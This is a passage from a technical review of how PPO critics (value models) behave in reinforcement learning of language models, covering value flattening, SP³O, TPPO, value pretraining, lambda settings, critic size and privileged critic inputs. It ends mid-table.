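Li and colleagues offer two explanations. One comes from the critic's loss. At lambda 1, the target at every token is the same final reward $R$. Write $v_t$ for the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ for the average prediction over the answer. Then $v_t - R = (v_t - \bar v) + (\bar v - R)$. When we square this and average over the answer, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average add up to zero:

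$$\text{mean}_t\big[(v_t-R)^2\big] = (\bar v-R)^2 + \text{Var}_t[v_t].$$

The first term on the right measures how well the average prediction fits the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so any rise or fall in them adds to the loss.

In the three-sentence reply to a customer, the true values before each sentence were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. They average 0.5 and the reward was 0, so an exact critic has a loss of $0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31$. A critic that predicts 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25, so on this reply training favours it, even though it misses both the good opening and the invented refund policy.

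Squared error is still a suitable loss, because with unlimited data the true values minimise it. Across all replies with the same correct opening, the exact critic has an average loss of 0.16, against 0.25 for the flat prediction, because most of those replies go on to an accurate second sentence and win approval. But long answers almost never repeat word for word, so the training data usually contain a given partial answer only once, with one outcome. The critic can learn that a step is harmful only by generalising from similar steps in other answers, and where it fails to, a flat prediction has the lower loss. How well it generalises may depend partly on its size and expressiveness. Shan and colleagues examined these factors by fitting two critics to the same fixed value function, a standard one and one that writes out its reasoning.

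Li and colleagues' other explanation is that neighbouring tokens produce nearly the same update. If the critic's last layer computes $v_t = w^\top h_t$, where $h_t$ is the network's internal representation of the text so far, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$ is $2(v_t - R)\,h_t$. Two neighbouring partial answers differ by a single token, so their representations are similar, and so are their gradients. Training on a 2,000-token answer therefore pushes the predictions for long stretches of text in much the same direction, towards one outcome. Li and colleagues found that gradients were more alike at nearby positions than at distant ones, which fits this explanation.

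They also looked for flattening in FrozenLake, a small test problem where an agent whose moves are partly random tries to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The true value of each square is the chance of reaching the goal from there. As they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate, so flattening isn't unique to language. Overlap between neighbouring texts can't be the cause in FrozenLake, because a position on a grid doesn't contain all the earlier positions, as a partial answer does. The critic may simply have needed more training on the larger grids.

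### Training the critic at three points per answer

Li and colleagues' remedy, Sparse Proximal Policy Optimization (SP³O), trains the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction for every token, and nothing else about PPO changes.

To test whether the critic followed the rises and falls better, they compared its predictions with Monte Carlo values after subtracting each answer's average from both. The squared error was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than with ordinary PPO at the 30%, 60% and 90% points. These are also the points where SP³O trains the critic, so the improvement in between could be smaller. The policy improved as well:

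| Average accuracy | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B model | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Mathematics, 8B model | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Other reasoning, 4B model | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Other reasoning, 8B model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

One of Li and colleagues' own checks makes it less certain that redundant updates are the main problem. With three points chosen at random, the 4B model scored only 36.6% in mathematics, slightly below ordinary PPO. They take this as a sign that the points need to be well spaced. But the closest two of three random points are on average an eighth of the answer apart, or 500 tokens in a 4,000-token answer. Random placement therefore also removes nearly all the redundant updates, and it should have improved the score if those updates were the main problem.

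Training the critic near the end of the answer may matter more. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 44.1%, and the repetition rate rose from 1.1% to 18.3%. The reward was the same in both runs, and at lambda 1 the critic provided only a baseline, but a small change in where the critic trained still affected how often the policy repeated itself.

### Noticing a mistake too late

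Critics do learn something about the answer they are scoring. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on mathematics for 800 steps, then had it score 1,024 answers cut off at various lengths. They measured how often it scored an answer that turned out correct above one that turned out incorrect, where guessing would give 50%. Across different problems, its accuracy was 96% after only 256 tokens, largely because it recognised which problems were hard. Among attempts at the same problem, accuracy began near 50% and reached 84% by 4,096 tokens. The low early accuracy may not reflect a flaw in the critic, since attempts that have barely begun may hardly differ in true value.

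A critic can rank two attempts correctly near the end and still miss the step where one of them went wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this from preliminary experiments on mathematical answers. The critic's prediction fell when the text reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier error that led to it. The true value falls at the error, because the policy is likely to fail from there. When lambda is low, training with a critic that reacts late penalizes the step that exposes the error instead of the error itself, and the policy may well be starting to correct itself at that step.

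### Tracking changes through log-odds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether critics correctly predict the direction of changes in value within a response. At five stages of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, they took 512 answers, estimated the value at nine points in each with 128 continuations per point, and checked whether the critic's prediction moved the same way as the Monte Carlo value between neighbouring points. PPO's critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, the model correctly worked out that $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then wrongly concluded that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

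Their remedy, Tracking-Value PPO or TPPO, builds on a property of values when the reward is either 0 or 1. Once the policy has written token $y_t$, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of success as

$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\,P(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The new chance of failure is the same expression with $1-V(s_t)$ in place of $V(s_t)$ and $R=0$ in place of $R=1$. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

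$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(y_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

On this scale, called log-odds, each token adds an amount that depends on how much more common it is in successful answers than in failed ones. In the refund example, the odds of approval after the correct first sentence are 4 to 1. The invention appears in 5% of the approved replies with that opening and in 80% of the rejected ones, a ratio of 1 to 16. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 4, or the earlier value of 0.2.

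TPPO's critic has the same structure. At each position it outputs an adjustment $f(s_i)$, adds up the adjustments so far, and converts the total into a probability:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big).$$

The algebra doesn't guarantee that the adjustments are right, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because some running total of adjustments can produce any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1. But it does change the network's task. TPPO's critic carries the last prediction forward and only has to output the change, whereas a standard critic works out each prediction afresh from the whole text. TPPO's critic learns only from final outcomes, using the cross-entropy loss common for yes-or-no predictions. Each adjustment affects all later predictions, so the errors in all those predictions help to train it.

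### Does better credit assignment explain the gains?

To test the new design by itself, Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed 8-billion-parameter policy. The standard critic got the direction of change right 50.51% of the time, or 50.70% with the cross-entropy loss. TPPO's critic was right 52.71% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Yet in full training, TPPO raised the average mathematics score from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

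Sign accuracy may understate the critic's usefulness. It counts every change equally, including tiny ones whose measured direction is mostly noise. A critic that detected a few large drops could be useful despite a poor score. When Wang and colleagues kept only changes larger than one standard error, TPPO's accuracy rose to 53.94%, but about a third of intervals with no real change would pass that filter by chance. The gap between the critics also widened in full training, to between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the last four stages, mainly because PPO's critic got worse. Even a slight tendency in the right direction can add up over millions of tokens.

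However, the main experiments used lambda 1, where the average update is the same whatever the critic predicts. Better tracking therefore can't help the policy learn, on average, which steps were good. It can make the updates less noisy or change the effect of clipping, but both are less direct than credit assignment in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues also ran TPPO at lambda 0.95 and lambda 0, and it beat PPO at both settings. The lambda 0 run is their best evidence for credit assignment, because nearly all of its training signal comes from changes in the critic's predictions.

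They also report that TPPO's advantages agreed in sign with advantages based on Monte Carlo values more often than PPO's did, by 15 to 20 points at the last four stages. Sign agreement is weak evidence about the critic, however. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage $R - \hat V$ is positive for every correct answer and negative for every incorrect one, as long as the prediction lies between 0 and 1. The signs can disagree only if the critic predicts a value outside that range, or if all the sampled continuations turn out the same way as the original answer, which makes the Monte Carlo advantage zero.

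That second situation probably accounts for most of the gain. Wang and colleagues tested each critic on its own policy's answers, and their counts show how often the Monte Carlo value changed at all between neighbouring points. It changed more often in the answers of TPPO's policy, by almost the same margin as the gain in sign agreement:

| Training step | TPPO's gain in advantage sign agreement | TPPO's lead in share of intervals where the value changed |
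|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 15.3 points | 13.8 points |
| 300 | 16.6 points | 14.8 points |
| 400 | 19.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 500 | 19.4 points | 18.9 points |

The difference therefore seems to lie in the policies. PPO's policy increasingly wrote answers whose outcome was settled earlier than in TPPO's answers. TPPO's policy also kept more variety in its token choices, and its updates were smaller. This pattern resembles the early commitment that Chung and colleagues found with badly chosen baselines more than it resembles a failure to credit the right steps.

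The form of the critic's output also matters. TPPO's predictions are limited to between 0 and 1, and Qi and colleagues had already found that this restriction alone could stabilise training at lambda 0.99. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a standard critic with the same restriction and the cross-entropy loss beat ordinary PPO but did worse than TPPO. The running total trained with squared error deteriorated early and did much worse than either.

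It is also unclear how far the gains would carry over to another setup. On much the same seven mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.6% before training in Li and colleagues' tests and 23.1% in Wang and colleagues'. After ordinary PPO, it scored 48.5% and 37.5%, and the gap was similar with GRPO. The two teams, which share several members, trained on different problems. The choice of data and settings therefore mattered more than TPPO, and in the stronger setup a repaired critic added only 2 points.

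Better credit assignment is probably part of the explanation, but these results don't separate its effect from that of steadier training. Running PPO at lambda 1 with Monte Carlo values as the baseline would help separate them, because it would show how much even a nearly perfect critic could add at that setting.

### What might differ with a preference reward

The same test would work with a reward model, which can score every sampled continuation. The value would then be an expected score, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes from a probability of being correct. TPPO's log-odds formula would need adapting because it assumes a reward of 0 or 1. If the reward includes the KL penalty, the critic's target also changes from token to token, because fewer penalties remain as the answer goes on. Squared error would then move the predictions towards a gradual slope instead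 of a flat line.

Values may also change less abruptly than in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin an answer, because a rater's opinion of a reply's tone or thoroughness may build up over many sentences. A flat critic would then lose less, though an invented refund policy could still cause a sudden drop. The critic also gets more information about each answer from a graded score than from a pass or fail. As in mathematics, it has to follow a policy that keeps changing, while the reward model normally stays fixed, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes.

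The existing evidence from preference training is indirect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO and a simple method with a moving-average baseline, neither of which estimates the value of partial responses, consistently earned higher reward-model scores than PPO. That result is consistent with values changing little within a response, but also with values changing a lot and PPO's critic failing to track them. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) proposed using PPO's critic to guide a search through partial responses towards more preferable ones, which could work only if the critic's estimates for unfinished text are informative. Monte Carlo values from a policy trained on preferences would show whether values change little or the critic fails to track the changes.

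## How do the critic's design and training shape its errors?

Designers control much of what makes a critic inaccurate. They choose the weights it starts from, the target it learns from, the range of its predictions, its size, and how closely its training is tied to the policy's. Nearly all the experiments on these choices use mathematics or agent tasks with automatically checked results. Two use an AI judge, which is closer to preference training.

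### Starting from the reward model

A critic that starts from the reward model inherits its tendency, found by Yuan and colleagues, to give lower scores when more of the answer is missing. The reward model's training didn't determine what it should output partway through an answer. Leaving aside the KL penalty, true values stay level on average as an answer goes on, because an accurate forecast already accounts for everything that might come next.

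Yuan and colleagues' remedy is value pretraining. They freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the rewards those answers receive. Policy training starts only after the critic has converged. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the fast stage as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slow stage as it learning which text tends to lead to success. The slow stage seems to matter. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. They attribute the drop at 150 steps to overfitting, but the test is small enough that chance may also have affected the result.

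Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, isolated the effect of pretraining. Their method makes seven changes to PPO, and with all seven a 32-billion-parameter model scored 60% on AIME 2024. They then removed one change at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| All seven changes | 60% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate lambdas for critic and policy | 33% |
| Without a lambda that depends on answer length | 45% |
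| Without any one of the four other changes | 46–55% |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |

The three changes to the critic or how it is used mattered most. When the critic was not pretrained, training collapsed as it did in ordinary PPO, with answers becoming drastically shorter, even though the other six changes were still in place.

These experiments probably overstate the problem for preference training. Their reward came from a rule-based checker, but the critic started from a model that measured something else. In preference training, that starting model measures the same thing as the reward, so the only remaining error is the slope in the critic's scores over unfinished text.

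Pretraining can also introduce an error. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, point out that a policy at the start of training writes few answers that are both long and correct, so a critic that learns only from this policy may associate length with failure. That association is accurate for the early policy, but it becomes a bias against long answers once the policy gets better at them. *S3AC* therefore pools answers from policies of different strengths, which improved the critic's early predictions and the policy's progress. However, a stronger policy would complete the same partial answer successfully more often, so the critic's initial predictions are for a mixture of policies, and it depends on later training to fit them to the policy being trained.

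Shen and colleagues also found a problem in the critic's new output layer, or value head. If the head computes $v = w^\top h$ from the network's internal representation $h$, and the prediction error is $e = v - R$, the gradient for the head's weights is $e\,h$, while the gradient that reaches the rest of the network is $e\,w$. A new head has small weights, so its own gradient is much larger. Training normally scales down all the gradients together when their total size exceeds a limit. If the head's gradient has size 50 and the rest of the network's has size 1, a limit of 1 shrinks both about fiftyfold, and the rest of the network, which interprets the text, hardly learns. They raised the limit from 1 to 10. They also gave the head very small starting weights, which keeps the first predictions near zero, the midpoint of their reward range of −1 to 1.

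### Targets that contain the critic's own predictions

Many PPO implementations train the critic on the estimated advantage plus the critic's previous prediction. At lambda 1, this target is the final reward. At lower values, it mixes the reward with the critic's previous predictions for later parts of the answer. Early in a long answer, the reward has almost no weight in the target, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own previous predictions. An initial error there can last a long time because corrections spread backward from the end of the answer over many updates.

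Such a target also makes the critic look more accurate than it is. When Qi and colleagues trained a critic this way, its explained variance against that target quickly approached 1, but policy training remained unstable. They then trained the critic on the final reward instead and kept lambda at 0.99 for the policy. Training became faster and more stable, and explained variance, now measured against actual rewards, fell to a believable level.

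Yuan and colleagues had proposed these separate lambdas a year earlier. With the critic's lambda fixed at 1, they varied the policy's:

| Policy's lambda | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 34.3% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 29.4% |

*DeepSeek-R1* reported the opposite, that PPO did better at lambda 1 than at 0.95. The quality of the critic may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues had pretrained their critic and kept its own predictions out of its training target, so it was safer to use in training the policy.

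Their experiment is weaker evidence about the critic's target than it appears. The run they describe as lacking separate lambdas matches the lambda 1 run's score of 29.4% and its results on two further measures, so it probably used lambda 1 for both the critic and the policy. If so, the critic's target was already sound, and the 12-point gain came from lowering the policy's lambda. The evidence for the better target comes mainly from the controlled comparison by Qi and colleagues, and from the 27 points that Yue and colleagues lost without separate lambdas.

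### Predictions outside the possible range

A standard value head can output any number, even when the reward can only be 0 or 1. The restriction that stabilised training for Qi and colleagues passes the head's output $z$ through a curve that levels off at both ends of the reward range:

$$V = (1-w)\,R_{\min} + w\,R_{\max}, \qquad w = \frac{\arctan z}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The weight $w$ always lies between 0 and 1, so the prediction can't leave the range.

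Restricting the critic's predictions to the range of possible true values limits the bias in a token's advantage. When lambda is below 1, that bias is a weighted sum of the critic's later errors, with weights that add up to at most 1, so it can't exceed the largest of those errors. If both the predictions and the true values lie between 0 and 1, neither the errors nor the bias can exceed 1. An unrestricted critic might credit a phrase with more than the best possible outcome is worth.

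Restricting the critic's output also helped on a larger set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, where removing the restriction slowed learning and lowered the score on AIME 2025. The restriction limits the damage from extreme predictions but does little to correct flat ones. In the fixed-policy test by Wang and colleagues, a critic with restricted output was hardly better than the standard one at predicting which way the value would move.

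Qi and colleagues also tried their method on open-ended prompts, with an AI judge scoring each answer against a list of criteria. The policy learned faster with restricted predictions and unscaled advantages than with an ordinary critic or a group average, although the group method eventually caught up. The judge's scores had a known range, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural maximum or minimum, and the KL penalty can lower the total reward without limit. Clipping the total reward would give the critic a fixed range but would also change what the policy optimises.

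### Adjusting lambda to the length of the answer

Because a fixed lambda gives the final reward less weight the longer the answer, Yue and colleagues set the policy's lambda according to the answer's length $L$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The final reward's weight for the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. The constant $\alpha$ determines how much the policy depends on the critic, and research teams have chosen very different values for it. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5, as do Shen and colleagues.

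| $\alpha$ | Used by | Weight of final reward, first token | Weight of final reward, middle token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Yue and colleagues | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | Hou and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.72 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the first half of an answer still gets practically none of its training signal directly from the reward. But the formula does extend the stretch of later text that counts towards a token's credit, from an average of 20 tokens at $\lambda = 0.95$ to 400 in an 8,000-token answer. The 15 points that Yue and colleagues gained must come from this longer stretch. Their policy still depended on the critic nearly everywhere, which helps explain why removing value pretraining was so damaging.

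With a fixed lambda of 0.99, the model fit Qi and colleagues' small training set faster, but its accuracy on new problems declined after an early peak. A lambda of 1 avoided this decline. With the length-based rule and $\alpha$ at 0.4, the model learned faster than with a lambda of 1, and its accuracy declined less than with a fixed lambda of 0.99.

Because the rule sets lambda from the answer's final length, which the policy had not yet determined when it chose the token, it can slightly bias the advantages even when the critic is exact. If failed answers tend to be longer, they get a higher lambda, so late falls in value count for more than late rises. The effect should be small when answers to the same prompt have similar lengths.

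### Rescaling the advantages

Many implementations subtract the batch average from every advantage and divide by the standard deviation. Qi and colleagues object that updates should shrink as the policy approaches its best, and the division prevents this. Suppose the policy solves 99% of its problems and the critic correctly predicts 0.99 throughout. A success has an advantage of +0.01 and a failure −0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. After the division, the failure has an advantage of about −10. At a success rate of 99.9%, it would be about −32, so a single failure gets more weight as the policy improves.

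They also object that subtracting the average can turn a small positive advantage negative. This argument is weaker, because the sign change is sometimes a correction. If the critic underrates every partial answer by 0.1, every advantage at lambda 1 is 0.1 too high, and subtracting the average removes that error. Subtracting the average is a problem when the critic's errors differ between prompts, because it shifts the advantages on one prompt to compensate for errors on another.

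In their small-scale test, removing both steps left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on new problems, though only modestly on the larger problem set. In contrast, *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that removing rescaling lowered success on household tasks in a text-based simulator, from 94.6% to 89.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 96.1% to 95.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Rewards in that simulator went up to 10, so rescaling also kept the updates to a manageable size. Dividing by a fixed 10 might have done the same without enlarging the noise late in training.

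### Does a larger critic make smaller errors?

Shan and colleagues tested the effect of critic size separately from the rest of training. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success in mathematics, with ten random seeds per size. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size, then measured the critics' errors on 14,190 partial answers, using 16 continuations of each as the reference. The average error was similar at every size but varied sharply from seed to seed.

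Their explanation comes from complexity theory. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps per prediction. Such computations belong to a class called TC⁰, which theorists widely believe is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Some decision problems have values that are as hard to compute as anything in P. If the two classes differ, no standard critic can represent those values, whatever its size. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes the limit, because each new token adds more steps.

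The argument shows that some value functions are out of reach, but not that the value of a half-finished mathematics answer is one of them. The proof also concerns the values of the best possible policy, while a critic predicts the results of the current one. It also allows the reasoning to grow with the size of the problem, whereas Shan and colleagues limited the critic's reasoning to 1,024 tokens. The theory gives a reason to try a critic that reasons, but the case for using one depends on the experiments.

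Their critic, GenAC, keeps the language model's ability to write. After each segment of about 120 tokens, it writes a short analysis and then a score from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is the score divided by 10. Its error was lower than the standard critic's at every size, fell as size increased, and varied much less between seeds. It was also better at picking the best of several possible next segments:

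| Candidates | Guessing | Standard critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

On problems like those in training, GenAC's squared error was 0.053 and the standard critic's was 0.067. The gap was wider on less familiar science questions, where GenAC's error was 0.030 and the standard critic's was 0.058. Reasoning itself seems to account for most of GenAC's advantage, because its error on familiar problems stayed below the standard critic's when other parts of its design were removed. The error was 0.056 without the first training stage, in which GenAC imitates GPT-5's analyses, and 0.058 without the description of the policy in its prompt.

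The policy gained less. GenAC's policy averaged 51.9% over six mathematics tests, while three runs with a pretrained standard critic scored 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%. Shan and colleagues say GenAC is clearly distinguished from these runs, but they report only one run of it, and it leads the best of the others by 0.7 points. Each GenAC training step took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO step. Since the experiments used lambda 1, a test at a lower lambda would better measure how much the critic's accuracy helps the policy.

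### Small critics and pairs of critics

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about critic size in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, where they trained policies for mathematics with critics much smaller than the policy. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less well than a full-sized one. A single 1.7-billion critic also worked for the 8-billion policy but failed with a 14-billion one, where a 4-billion critic succeeded. When they used pairs of critics with the 8-billion policy, its best score rose steadily with the critics' size.

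The two studies measure different things. Shan and colleagues let each critic converge on a fixed policy, while Liu and colleagues' critics had to adapt to a policy that was still training, which a larger model may do from fewer examples. Chance could also explain some of the trend. Critics of the same size varied widely between seeds in Shan and colleagues' test, and Liu and colleagues plan to test a wider range of seeds in future work.

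Averaging two critics helps only if they make different mistakes. If each has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Averaging two critics doesn't help if they are perfectly correlated. Liu and colleagues found that two critics were nearly so when they started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same answers. Dividing the answers to each prompt between the critics made their predictions differ and improved the policy. Adding a third critic helped little. But averaging can't remove a mistake that both critics share, such as a tendency to underrate unfinished text.

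Liu and colleagues report that two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy where a single one had failed. That comparison changed more than the number of critics. The two-critic version also skipped updates at the 20% of positions where the critics agreed most, on the theory that little can be learned there, and it changed how training encouraged variety. Skipping those updates could discard useful training signal, because two critics from the same pretrained model may agree about a passage when both underestimate its importance.

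### Sharing a network with the policy

Putting the policy and the critic in one network saves more memory than shrinking the critic, but it gives the critic another way to affect the policy. Training the shared weights combines two gradients,

$$\nabla L_{\text{policy}} + c\,\nabla L_{\text{value}},$$

and the second changes the weights that produce the policy's text. The cancellation of baseline errors at lambda 1 offers no protection here, because this effect doesn't pass through the advantage at all. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two networks for this reason.

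Liang and colleagues use one model as both policy and critic for agent tasks. They reserve two vocabulary tokens that the model never outputs and compute the value from the difference between the scores the model gives them. On the household tasks, success rates were 94.6%, 96.1% and 98.7% for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, compared with 93.0%, 95.8% and 97.9% for PPO with a separate critic. Peak memory fell by 15–36% and time per step by about 23%.

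The result depended on keeping the critic's targets small. Their rewards went up to 10, and they divided the targets by 10 before training. Without this step, success fell to 80.5% for the smallest model and 85.7% for the middle one, the largest drop from any change they tested. They suggest that predicting large values forces large changes in the model's vocabulary scores and so disturbs its language. A simpler possible explanation is that targets ten times as large produce errors and gradients up to ten times as large, so value learning has more influence on the shared weights. Reducing $c$ instead of the targets would show which explanation is right, but in both, the critic interferes with the policy.

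*ADAPT* (2026) describes a navigation system for industrial sites that compromises between a shared and a separate critic network. The critic uses the policy's internal representation, but its gradients stop before they reach the shared network. This prevents interference with that network while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the rewards. However, the critic can use only the information that the policy's training preserves.

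Liang and colleagues also make one prediction per turn instead of one per token. Hou and colleagues tested that choice on mathematics with a Python tool and found that per-token predictions did better. After 400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 89.8% with token-level values, and 87.3% and 85.8% with two kinds of turn-level values. Hou and colleagues skip the tool's output when computing advantages, since the policy didn't generate it. Otherwise, lambda's decay over a long printout would greatly weaken the signal from later tokens to earlier ones.

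### Keeping up with the policy

A separate critic can still fall behind. If the policy's chance of approval on a prompt rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the critic keeps predicting 0.5, the advantage averages +0.1 across the policy's responses. A critic that lags behind an improving policy therefore predicts too low a value, and low baselines made policies commit too early in Chung and colleagues' experiments. If the policy gets worse, or the raters' preferences change, the lagging critic predicts too high a value.

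Designers usually respond by training the critic faster than the policy. The critic's learning rate is twice the policy's in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, five times in Hou's and Shen's, and ten times in a small-scale test by Qi and colleagues. Hou and colleagues also update the critic twice per policy update. With only one critic update, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on AIME 2025 and from 74.8% to 69.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder test. Explained variance was also clearly lower after about 400 steps.

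Faster training can make a critic unstable. Hou and colleagues found that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and they traced these large gradients mostly to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Freezing those layers and training the rest made the gradients smaller and smoother. The effect on accuracy is less clear, because training all the layers instead lowered the AIME 2025 score to 90.6% but left the BeyondAIME score almost unchanged at 74.5%.

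Their most relevant test for preference training was a writing task in which the preferred style changed from cute to melodramatic, like a teenager with delusions of grandeur, and then to classical. An AI judge approved a text only if it was good and in the current style. They compared their critic with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. After each change, the policy trained with the critic recovered faster and reached a higher reward. The moving average lagged because it still included rewards from the old style. The average also ignored the prompt and the text so far, so the test doesn't show how much of the critic's advantage came from adapting quickly.

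### Which errors can teach a habit?

An error teaches the policy a particular habit when it repeatedly favours the same kind of text. The slope inherited from a reward model does this at lower lambdas, because it rewards any step that makes an answer look closer to finished. A critic that has seen few long successes pushes the policy in the same direction. Targets built from the critic's own predictions preserve an existing preference but don't create one. Lag also has a consistent direction, but it raises or lowers the advantages of everything the policy tries, so it mainly affects how soon the policy settles and leaves what it settles on largely to chance.

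Other errors have no consistent direction. A reasoning critic's scores vary from one sample to the next, and rescaling enlarges the remaining noise when the policy is nearly perfect. Such errors can make training unstable or slow, and may by chance lead a run to settle on a poor answer, but they don't push every run toward the same habit.

Critic errors that vary with the random seed can look random across training runs but be systematic within a single run. Ten runs may produce ten critics that err in different directions, but each run has only one critic. If that critic happens to overrate a confident tone, it may do so for thousands of updates, and at a lambda below 1 the policy can learn to sound confident. Another seed might produce a different habit, or none, so an average over several runs could hide what each policy had learned.

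## What should the critic be allowed to see?

The critic is used only during training, so its designers can give it information that the policy will never have. An ordinary critic has to work out much of a mathematics problem before it can judge a half-written solution, but a privileged critic can be given the answer. Some kinds of extra information spoil the update, and others help less than expected. Nearly all the experiments use tasks with checkable answers, but one uses an AI judge with grading rubrics.

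### The independence condition

A baseline cancels out of the average update because it is the same whichever token the policy picks. Extra information $z$ preserves this if it is independent of the next token $y$, given the text so far $h$:

$$P(z \mid h, y) = P(z \mid h).$$

For each value of $z$, the baseline $b(h,z)$ is then a fixed number that cancels as before. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition allows the critic to see anything fixed before the policy starts writing. It also allows other answers that the policy samples separately for the same prompt, along with their rewards. It excludes the rest of the answer being judged, its reward and any feedback on it, because these can depend on $y$.

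In the refund example, the assistant's second sentence is an invention 20% of the time, with a 20% chance of approval, and otherwise an accurate sentence with a 95% chance. Suppose a fact-checker reads each finished reply, and the critic learns whether the checker flagged an invention. If the flag has no effect on the rater, an exact critic at lambda 1 produces these averages:

| What the critic receives | Advantage of invention | Advantage of accurate sentence | Update to the invention's score |
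|---|---|---|---|
| Text so far | −0.60 | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Also a flag that catches half of all inventions | −0.33 | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| Also a flag that catches every invention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the critic sees the checker's flag, it predicts a reward of 0.2. The rater's likely disapproval is then no worse than predicted, so the policy is barely penalized for the invention. The policy learns less as the checker gets better. Giving the critic the reward itself also brings every advantage to zero.

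Letting the critic see later feedback can even reverse what the policy learns. Suppose the assistant asks the customer for details half the time. Asking raises the chance of getting them from 30% to 90%, and having them raises the chance of approval by 40 points. The question itself lowers that chance by 10 points because it is tedious, so overall, asking raises the chance of approval by 14 points. But if the critic's baseline for the decision to ask already accounts for whether the details arrived, subtracting it removes most of the credit for getting them. Asking then gets an average advantage of −0.03 and not asking gets +0.03, so the policy learns to stop asking.

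Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, tested the extreme case on mathematics by giving one critic the finished answer and its reward. This critic fitted its training targets perfectly, but on new answers its token-by-token predictions had zero correlation with those of their best critic. The correlation was 0.57 for a critic given no extra information and 0.70 for one given the reference answer.

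The critic can safely use information that arrives after an action if the action didn't cause it. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. Megan's skill becomes clear only during the game, but it can go into the baseline because Alice's play didn't cause it. Alice's mistakes then get little credit for the win. Mesnard and colleagues prove that such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged and, if it is exact, makes the advantages no noisier. In preference training, the baseline could similarly include a rater's general strictness if raters are assigned at random and the estimate of strictness leaves out the rating of the current answer.

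### Reference answers, solved puzzles and other attempts

Venkatraman and colleagues compared a privileged critic with an ordinary critic and with the group average. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in four experiments, all at lambda 1, with two or three random seeds each.

| Task | Extra information | Answers per prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assorted reasoning puzzles | Correct answer | 1 | Similar to the ordinary critic for much of training, then higher |
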